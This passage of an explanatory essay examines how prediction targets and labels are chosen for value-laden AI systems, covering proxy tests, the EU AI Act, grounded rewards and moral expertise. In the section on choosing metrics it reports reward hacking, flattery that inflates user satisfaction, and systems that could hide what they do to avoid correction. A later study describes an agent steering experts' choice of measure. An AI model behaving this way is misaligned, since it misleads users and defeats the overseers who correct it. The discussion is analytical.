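| Gender | 0.50 | 0.264 |

The model's AUC is much higher for separating white students from others than for separating students with high grades from those with low grades. But the model seems to predict grades better than race when measured by mean squared error, because its scores estimate an outcome that only half of the students achieve, while 93% of the students in the data were white. The scores contain a lot of information about race, but their average is far from 93%.

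A comparison like this can show that two labels favour different people, but not which label is right. The second label may also share the first one's flaw. An outsider still has to decide how large a difference should cause concern.

### Testing for the wrong target

Coston proposed a statistical test to make that last decision less arbitrary. The test needs at least one permissible proxy, which is a recorded outcome that can reasonably stand in for the target. It also needs an impermissible proxy, which is something the model should not predict, for ethical or practical reasons. For the admissions model, the permissible proxies were the two kinds of grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones were race and gender. For a tool that diagnoses depression, an impermissible proxy could be anxiety, because patients with anxiety may need different treatment.

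The test has four steps:

1. Use part of the data to convert the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. This corrects for differences such as the one between 93% and a half.
2. On the rest of the data, calculate each person's loss for every outcome.
3. Compare the losses. The model should satisfy E[*L*_impermissible] > E[*L*_permissible] for every permissible proxy, where *L* is the loss and E the average over people.
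4. Check that the difference is too large to be a likely result of chance.

When there are several permissible proxies, the third step ranks the losses for each person. With three permissible proxies and one impermissible proxy, the impermissible one would have an average rank of 2.5 if the model predicted all four equally well. A higher average means the model predicts it worse than the others, which is the desired result.

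A pass is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. A failure is inconclusive, because the model may be flawed or the dataset too small. Coston designed the test this way to limit the risk of wrongly clearing a model.

The admissions model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Another version, trained to make race hard to recover from its internal data, also failed for race.

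These results need some caution because the first step does not fully remove the effect of unequal group sizes. A model with no information about race could give every student a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of about 0.25. A model with no information about first-year grades could give every student a 50% chance of being above the median, for a loss of 0.69. Random scores would therefore seem to predict race better than they predict grades. The opposite can happen when the permissible outcome is the lopsided one, which could make the test too easy to pass.

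The AUC does not depend on group sizes in this way, so it is a useful check alongside the test. For the original model, an AUC of 0.89 for race supports the suspicion, and an AUC of 0.50 for gender supports the pass. The evidence against the version trained to hide race is weaker, because the correlation between its scores and race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original.

A second example shows other limits. COMPAS is a commercial program that gives criminal defendants risk scores from 1 to 10. Coston tested its scores on data from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The impermissible proxies were being under 25, to check whether the scores do more than pick out young defendants, and being Black. The scores did not pass for age, and they narrowly missed passing for race, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

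If the scores had passed the test for race, that would have shown only that they predict re-arrest better than race. The test takes the permissible proxy as given, so it cannot show whether re-arrest is a good measure of crime. Police don't detect every crime, and they arrest members of some groups more often even when rates of offending are the same. The data also cover only defendants whom judges released. Finally, the test checks only the outcomes somebody suspects, so a tester who had not thought of age would have missed that problem.

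### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to keep some of the records that these checks need. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must consider where their training, validation and testing data comes from and how they label it when managing that data. For personal data, they must also consider the original purpose of collection. Another clause covers assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents of the technical documentation, including the provenance of the data, the labelling procedures and what the system "is designed to optimise for".

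The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many current label sets could therefore stay undocumented for years. Most of the technical standards that should explain how to comply are also unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

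For now, medical AI in the EU must satisfy the rules for medical devices. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (van Kolfschooten, 2023) explains that manufacturers must obtain certification and prove that a device is effective and safe. It also describes labelling faults, such as using the same variables to identify heart disease in women and men. A model could score well against such labels and still miss disease in women, so proof of performance depends on the quality of the reference standard.

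The same is true of many research evaluations. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evaluating diagnostic AI, works through the example of a heart screening test given to 1,000 people, 200 of them "already confirmed cases". The test finds 160 of these, so its sensitivity is 80%. The calculation is the same whether a biopsy, a panel or a billing code confirmed the cases.

Reporting guidelines are meant to get researchers to describe their methods more fully. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, and STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose disease. These guidelines are not laws, and researchers often ignored a direct request for labelling instructions in the competitions that Rädsch and colleagues checked.

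Mukundan and colleagues propose going further than current law by having institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim about people that they base decisions on, such as "this patient needs extra care". It would set out the evidence for the claim, its limits, and what should happen if the evidence fails, which could include reconsidering past decisions. Voluntary US guidance already recommends consulting domain experts and documenting assumptions.

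Under the AI Act, the maker of the program that ranked patients by cost would have had to document its assumption that spending represents a need for care. A reviewer could then have challenged that assumption. But neither Article 10 nor Annex IV would have required the company to record who chose cost as the target, or whether any doctor, nurse or patient had a say.

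## Do value-laden tasks still need experts? The argument premise by premise

A developer who never asked an expert what a system should predict could defend that decision with an argument that many people in machine learning find convincing. It has three premises:

1. A capable learner needs only examples or rewards.
2. Developers can get those examples or rewards without experts.
3. Nobody needs expert judgment to settle what counts as success.

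If all three premises are true, the system needs no expert input, even for a task that involves value judgments. The first premise removes the need for expert rules, the second for expert labels, and the third for an expert to choose the target.

### Rewards from the world

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for the first premise in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had spent years building their own knowledge into programs. Each time, general methods of search and learning overtook those programs once computers became fast enough. Sutton concluded that developers should give a system the means to discover things rather than the discoveries people have already made.

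The CheXpert network fits this pattern, since it learned to read X-rays without any rules about what a disease looks like. But in Sutton's examples, people already agreed on what counted as success. The rules of chess define winning, and listeners can usually agree on which words a speaker said. The essay is therefore strong evidence about how to get better at a task, but it leaves open who should define it.

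Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extended the case to labels. Silver led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any person. He and Sutton object to what they call "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, a doctor might rate a health assistant's advice without finding out whether the user got better. A system trained this way cannot discover a better strategy if its raters fail to appreciate it. Obermeyer's call to "learn from nature" has a similar motive.

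Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts. Their health assistant would learn from the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and their language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, by reporting how a cake tasted or how much a headache hurts. Silver and Sutton therefore accept a person's opinion if it describes a result, but not if it predicts one.

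Silver and Sutton argue from history that AI must test its ideas against the world or become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained 5,000 years ago on experts' answers might have explained physical events by spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People went beyond each of these views by testing their ideas this way.

This is a good argument about physics, but it is harder to apply to a question such as slavery. A system that learned from the reports of enslaved people would have had overwhelming evidence of their suffering, which the experts of the time often ignored. But somebody would have had to include those reports in its reward, and many slave owners would have preferred to base the reward on the plantation's profits.

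### What makes a proof checker different

Mathematics best supports the case for learning without expert judges. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs.

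A formal proof is written in a language that a program can check. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The learner can therefore get a reward for each correct proof without a mathematician reading it, and it can find proofs that no mathematician would have thought promising.

Experts still contribute at the start. They wrote the first 100,000 proofs and built the checker, and somebody has to translate the problem into formal language. Suppose a program is meant to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the translator leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The program could then use sums like 4 = 1 + 3 and 6 = 1 + 5, and the checker would correctly accept the proof even though it doesn't prove the intended claim.

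Once the statement is right, however, the reward and the goal are the same, because any proof the checker accepts is a valid proof of the statement, which is what the mathematician wants. This isn't true of a health metric. A lower resting heart rate often goes with better fitness, but some drugs and heart diseases also lower it, so an assistant could earn its reward for a lower heart rate while its user became less healthy.

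A proof checker also has no trade-offs to make. A proof's validity doesn't depend on its length or elegance, and mathematicians with very different values accept the same verdict. A health assistant has to weigh sleep against exercise and comfort now against illness later. Finally, AlphaProof's failed attempts hurt nobody, but a health assistant cannot try a hundred million treatments to see which ones work.

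Silver and Sutton recognize part of this difference. They write that earlier game-playing systems did not progress from closed problems with a single, precise reward to open-ended ones with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards", but they think today's methods can. Machine-checked mathematics shows how much a learner can do with a reward that matches the goal, but it doesn't show how to find such a reward for medicine or child welfare.

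### Examples that no expert supplied

The first premise is largely true if the examples contain what the learner needs. But examples alone do not show what would have happened after a different decision. Accurate records of pneumonia deaths still made asthma look protective, and doctors noticed the problem because they knew asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients.

The second premise depends on what "without experts" means. Developers can often avoid paying experts for labels, as in the knee study, which used patients' reports of pain. In other cases, they reuse work that experts have already done. CheXzero needed no separate labels for its training images because radiologists had already written reports on them. Language models similarly learn from textbooks, medical articles and works of philosophy during pretraining, so their developers may still rely on experts' writing even if they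 hire no experts.

Another difficulty with rewards from the world is that learning by trial and error can require experiments that could harm people. To find out whether a user with high blood pressure could manage without medication, a health assistant might have to recommend stopping it. Someone has to predict which experiments are too dangerous and rule them out in advance. Silver and Sutton want to move away from this sort of prejudgment, but for some treatments there is no acceptable alternative.

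Neither difficulty refutes the second premise. Developers can get many useful labels and rewards without asking an expert about each case, especially when the outcome is easy to observe and the system's mistakes do little harm. For value-laden tasks, most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

### Choosing and weighing the metrics

Silver and Sutton argue that the world offers many possible rewards, including profit, exam results, likes, income, pain, energy consumption and cost. Using cost as the label led a commercial health program to favour white patients over equally ill Black patients. Having many measurable quantities makes the choice among them more important.

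An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A health assistant is comparing two suggestions for a user who wants to be fitter. It gives a suggestion one point for each beat per minute it takes off the user's resting heart rate, and one point for each 1,000 steps a day it adds. The developers have not decided how much weight to give sleep.

| | Run before work | Earlier bedtime |
|---|---|---|
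| Resting heart rate | 6 beats lower | 1 beat lower |
| Daily steps | 4,000 more | No change |
| Sleep | 30 minutes less | 45 minutes more |
| Score if 15 minutes of sleep is worth 1 point | 8 | 4 |
| Score if 15 minutes of sleep is worth 3 points | 4 | 10 |

Both scores come from the same measurements, all of which the assistant could predict perfectly. The recommendation changes when 15 minutes of sleep is worth more than 1.8 points. A doctor can estimate how lost sleep affects the risk of heart disease. But the user may also care about being alert at work or having an hour alone in the evening.

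Silver and Sutton have an answer to this. The user would state a goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn it into a reward by selecting and combining signals. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the reward. The result is a process with two levels:

- The assistant acts so as to maximize a reward *R*, calculated from signals such as heart rate and sleep.
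- The user's feedback changes *R* so as to maximize the user's satisfaction.

They expect a small amount of feedback to guide a large amount of learning. If a user complained of feeling tired after weeks of early runs, sleep would count for more, and nobody would have to ask a doctor how to weigh it against exercise.

User satisfaction is a good measure when a goal concerns only the user and the user can notice the results. It works less well when harm is delayed or has no symptoms. High blood pressure usually causes no discomfort, and a painkiller that relieves headaches may damage the stomach or kidneys over several years. A satisfied user would not know anything was wrong. Satisfaction is also a kind of rating, and an assistant might raise it by praising the user instead of improving their health.

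It is also unclear whose satisfaction should count when a decision affects other people. A call to a child welfare hotline involves the staff member who answers, the parents, the child and the person making the report. Parents may be more satisfied if nobody investigates, and the child may be too young to give feedback. Someone has to decide who counts as the "user" before using feedback to judge the decision.

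Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a more basic objection. Systems often earn rewards in ways their designers never wanted. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. A very capable fitness assistant might find that forcing its user to exercise was the surest way to get a low heart rate and a high step count. User feedback can only choose among the available ways of combining these signals, so it does not make a powerful system safe if the system would do something dangerous under all of them.

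When developers notice such failures now, they change the reward. Silver and Sutton rely on something similar when they suggest that feedback could "identify and correct any misalignment". The critics accept that this works for current systems, but expect it to fail once a system can foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding what it is doing. They think a safe reward probably exists, though nobody yet knows what it is.

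How much this objection matters for an ordinary health app depends on how capable and independent the app is. The objection also gives doctors no special authority. If the critics are right, a panel of cardiologists would do no better than a satisfied user at writing a reward that remains safe when a powerful system maximizes it. Defining success would then take expertise that nobody has yet.

### Asking a model to choose the target

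Perhaps an AI system could choose the target itself. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested part of this idea with 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked each model to write code to predict an outcome in child welfare, health care or employment. The model received a description of the problem, an explanation of each data column and ten example rows.

All three settings involved decision dependency, because some families had been investigated, some patients had received extra care and some job seekers had received training. The researchers wanted to predict what would happen without these interventions. Code passed if it used a suitable method, such as learning only from people who had not received the intervention. Code that simply learned from everyone's recorded outcomes counted as predicting the wrong outcome.

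The researchers used four datasets, two of them versions of the child welfare records. For each dataset, they asked each of 11 models for 30 responses to each of seven versions of the prompt, for a total of 9,240 responses. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 11, scored all the responses, and one of the researchers checked samples of its scores. The table shows how often the code aimed at the intended target for three of the seven prompt versions.

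| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, plain description of the decision and its effects | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, plain description of the decision and its effects | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Older models, full instructions | 99% | 100% | 99% |
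| Newer models, full instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plain description explained how the help could change the outcome and when people would use the predictions, but it did not name the target or any statistical method. The newer models were therefore already technically able to solve the problem, but seldom did so for health care or child welfare without an explanation of what the prediction was for. They did better on employment, possibly because researchers have written a lot about that dataset.

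The responses often identified the problem without fixing it. With no guidance, 57% of the newer models' responses on child welfare explained that investigations affect the outcome but still used the wrong target. Most of these responses included a warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. A careful analyst could have acted on the warning, but someone who only ran the code would have missed it.

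These percentages measure agreement with a target the researchers chose, which the prompt without guidance did not state. Predicting recorded outcomes could be right for a different question, such as how many new reports the hotline is likely to receive next year, but the models could not infer which question mattered unless someone specified it. The researchers also scored the code without running it, and the child welfare records were synthetic.

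Even the successful health care responses predicted what a patient's care would cost without extra help, because the researchers had supplied cost as the outcome. Zhang and Coston point out that correcting for earlier decisions does not make cost a good measure of need. A response could score perfectly on their test and still repeat the commercial program's mistake of using cost as a stand-in for need.

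The results also show why people who know the setting are still useful. The best guidance did not need statistical notation, at least for newer models, but someone had to know that an investigation can lead to help for a family and that staff would use the prediction before deciding whether to investigate. A hotline worker could supply this knowledge without writing any code. Its value also depends on the assumptions behind it. When Zhang and Coston told the models to learn only from people who had received no help, they nearly always did so. Yet the newer models named an assumption that this method requires in only 21% of their responses, and the older models did so in 2%.

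### Experts who follow the agent's choice

An expert in charge of a task does not necessarily choose its target. People usually assume that experts working with an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences.

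In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each participant used an AI agent to evaluate an advice service for an invented farming cooperative, and recommended whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. They had to make four choices about the analysis, including whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip that participants did not know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

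Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report 92% for the measure of productivity. Those who had already taken a side were much more likely to change their minds if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose the advice leads farmers to spend more on fertilizer, so that yield per hectare rises by 5% and operating costs per hectare rise by 6%. The service then looks successful if judged by yield per hectare, but yield relative to costs has fallen by about 1%. In the study, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

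More than half of the participants still rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A reader of their reports would have thought that 50 experts had chosen for themselves how to measure success.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in any single case. The agent may also have improved other parts of the work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, though the comparison was not randomized. The experts may have gained accuracy while giving up much of their influence over the choice of measure. If many teams used an agent with the same preference, their agreement would look like a consensus among independent experts.

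The study covered one invented task, and participants who answered to a real cooperative might have argued more. Even so, it weakens a common defence of expert input, since a developer cannot assume that an expert's signature on the report means the target reflects that expert's judgment. Experts' own judgment would be easier to identify if they were asked to write down their preferred measure before consulting the agent.

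### Facts, trade-offs and the right to decide

The dispute about experts is easier to settle if we separate three roles: knowing the facts, choosing the trade-off, and having the right to decide. One person can fill all three, as when a doctor treats their own headache, but in most decisions at hospitals and public agencies, different people fill them.

Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. The first would probably live another 12 years with it, and the second another nine. The second patient has waited eight months longer and has a history of alcohol abuse.

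Transplant doctors are the obvious people to estimate the 12 and nine years of survival, although a model trained on good outcome data might do it better. Neither can learn from survival data alone whether three extra years of life should count for more than eight months of waiting, or whether the history of alcohol abuse should matter beyond its effect on survival. Even a surgeon who has thought carefully about both questions does not automatically have the right to impose those views on everyone waiting for a liver.

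Someone can fill one of these roles without filling the others. A patient who misunderstands the risks of an operation still has the right to refuse it. A philosopher might weigh years of life against waiting times very carefully but have no authority over the waiting list, while a government with that authority might use it badly.

The roles also affect one another. Someone who has to weigh years of life against quality of life needs to know what life with liver disease is like, and doctors and patients can both help with that. It is difficult to get only facts from an expert who answers yes or no, because the answer also depends on how the expert weighs a wrong yes against a wrong no, as the pneumonia diagnoses in the veterans' hospitals did.

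Outcome data and machine learning can therefore replace much of the work experts do on factual questions. Whether experts should also choose the trade-offs depends partly on whether anyone can be an expert on questions of value.

### Are there moral experts?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that there can be moral experts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) quotes his claim that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, "may reasonably be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often" than someone without those advantages. On this view, moral philosophers would have a special claim to moral expertise.

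Singer's claim is modest, since it does not require philosophers to always be right or to agree. Anyone deciding about the liver could benefit from a person who notices that a rule about alcohol abuse might also apply to smoking, or that two arguments for the rule contradict each other. People can learn to do this, just as they can learn to find errors in a proof.

Schuster and Kilov reply that the candidates for moral expertise disagree too much to be a useful source of labels. Philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality. Religious leaders, social critics and policy makers also disagree. An early program called MedEthEx illustrates the problem. A medical ethicist trained it by rating how strongly each possible response to a case satisfied or violated four duties, such as respecting a patient's choices and avoiding harm, and marking the best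 response. The program inferred a rule that fitted those judgments. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its developers had to choose one.

Experts in other fields disagree as well, but Schuster and Kilov, citing the philosopher Sarah McGrath, point out that no independent test can show which of two moral philosophers is right. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle the question. *Limitations of Computational Morality* similarly says that developers can test a cancer-detection system for safety, but that it is much less clear how to test a general chatbot that gives moral advice.

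Medicine differs from moral questions, but less than the example suggests. Pathologists have no gold standard for cancer either. But doctors can follow patients for years and learn which kinds of mole turn out to be dangerous. On a moral question, people may also disagree about the outcomes.

McGrath has also written about moral deference, which means adopting a moral belief only because somebody else holds it. It seems sensible to take a botanist's word that a mushroom is poisonous, even if you have no idea why, but strange to take someone's word that eating meat is wrong. One explanation is that nobody knows whom to trust on moral questions. Another is that people should understand the reasons for their moral views, and they can't learn those reasons from being told only the conclusion.

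Both explanations raise problems for moral labels. A philosopher who explains why past alcohol abuse should not count gives other people an argument they can examine and reject. If the philosopher only labels 1,000 cases, the model learns the verdicts without the argument, and its users have to defer to someone they may never have heard of. Moral expertise, if it exists, is probably more useful for discussing the target than for labeling examples.

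### The claims of patients and the public

The best argument for letting patients choose a trade-off is that they live with the result, whether they are deciding to have surgery for an early breast lesion, accept the risk of a knee operation or give up an hour of sleep for a run.

Unlike most patients, doctors have seen many people live with each outcome. Patients may overestimate how bad a disability would be or underestimate how tiring a treatment is, so doctors have reason to describe what other patients experienced. But this experience doesn't give doctors' own preferences extra weight, and doctors also have interests of their own, such as avoiding lawsuits.

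A patient's wishes cannot settle who gets a donor liver, since each patient on the list has a reason to want it. Schuster and Kilov write about decisions of this kind, in which an AI system affects many people who reasonably disagree. They argue that people could have a good epistemic or political reason to accept a decision they dislike. The epistemic reason is that the system is likely to be morally right, as a pilot is likely to be right about flying. The political reason is that the decision came from a fair procedure, as when the losing side accepts an election result.

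They then ask whether training on a crowd's judgments provides either reason. A face recognition system can learn from clear photographs and then identify blurry ones that people cannot recognize. Its developers can trust it because they know who is in some of the blurry photographs and can check its answers. A system trained on easy moral cases might also extend what it learned to hard ones, but nobody has a set of hard cases with known answers. A prejudice that most people share, such as one against the old, could therefore go undetected.

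The political reason also fails, in their view, even if everyone affected takes part. Their example is whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people would debate a rule, know what they were voting for and see how their votes produced the result. People who label individual transplant cases don't know what rule the system will learn from their answers, and can't find out what difference their answers made.

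Schuster and Kilov extend both criticisms to the rating methods behind chatbots and to Constitutional AI. They require only that everyone affected should have some good reason to accept the system, even if they also have reasons against it. But they also hold that if even one reasonable person rejects the method in principle, the claim that everyone could agree to it fails. Many ordinary institutions might not meet such a demanding standard; hospitals and medical committees, for example, set rules every day that no electorate has debated.

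Their argument is most convincing against the idea that collecting judgments is the same as holding a vote, but it does not rule out combining the two. A public body could use crowd labels to find out what people think about many detailed cases, write the resulting rule in plain language, and then debate and approve it. Transplant doctors would advise the body on survival, philosophers could look for inconsistencies, and patients could describe what waiting is like. The rule's authority would come from the public decision, even if a model had drafted it.

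### Models that already know moral arguments

Some philosophers think that language models have made human moral experts less necessary as a source of moral knowledge. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defend an optimistic view of what models can do. They reanalysed *MoReBench* (2025), a test for which people with doctorates in moral philosophy or equivalent experience wrote rubrics listing what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should contain. Even the best models' open-ended answers missed more than a quarter of what the rubrics listed.

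Zhu and Lazar argued that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written rubrics while the models had written essays, so they asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' content. A further comparison counted the considerations that only one side had listed. Models had more than twice as many of these as the philosophers did.

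This is good evidence that models can identify most of what philosophers think is relevant to a case. But a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, almost as much as the best models. Either this knowledge is now easy to acquire, or the automated judge gives credit too readily. Listing considerations also doesn't settle how much each one matters. In the liver case, a model might list survival, waiting time, personal responsibility and equal treatment, and two people who accepted the list could still choose different patients.

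Zhu and Lazar accept that weighing considerations is a more advanced ability than listing them, and say they have only partial evidence that models make good final recommendations. They also cite sceptical work, including a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The models learned moral arguments from human writing, including the work of philosophers. Given the models' success, a developer may no longer need to hire an expert to list the considerations, but the models may still have needed experts' writing to learn the arguments.

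Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in *The New York Times*. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a preprint quoted by Scientific American, the researchers concluded that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

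As the word "perceived" in the paper's title suggests, the raters could judge whether advice sounded wise, but nobody had an independent way to check whether it was. GPT-4o can have matched moral expertise only if such expertise exists, and even then 900 people recruited online are not an obvious authority on who has it. Style may also have affected the ratings, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier study in which people compared a model's moral reasoning with that of university students.

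The result is still useful, because people often want clear, considerate and well-argued advice, and models can evidently provide it. A patient who is unsure about surgery might get a better discussion of the choice from a chatbot than from a hurried doctor, and can reject the chatbot's advice. A hospital that used the same model to allocate livers would be giving the model's judgment authority over people who had not asked for its advice. A high rating from 900 strangers would not give a patient who was denied a liver a reason to accept the decision.
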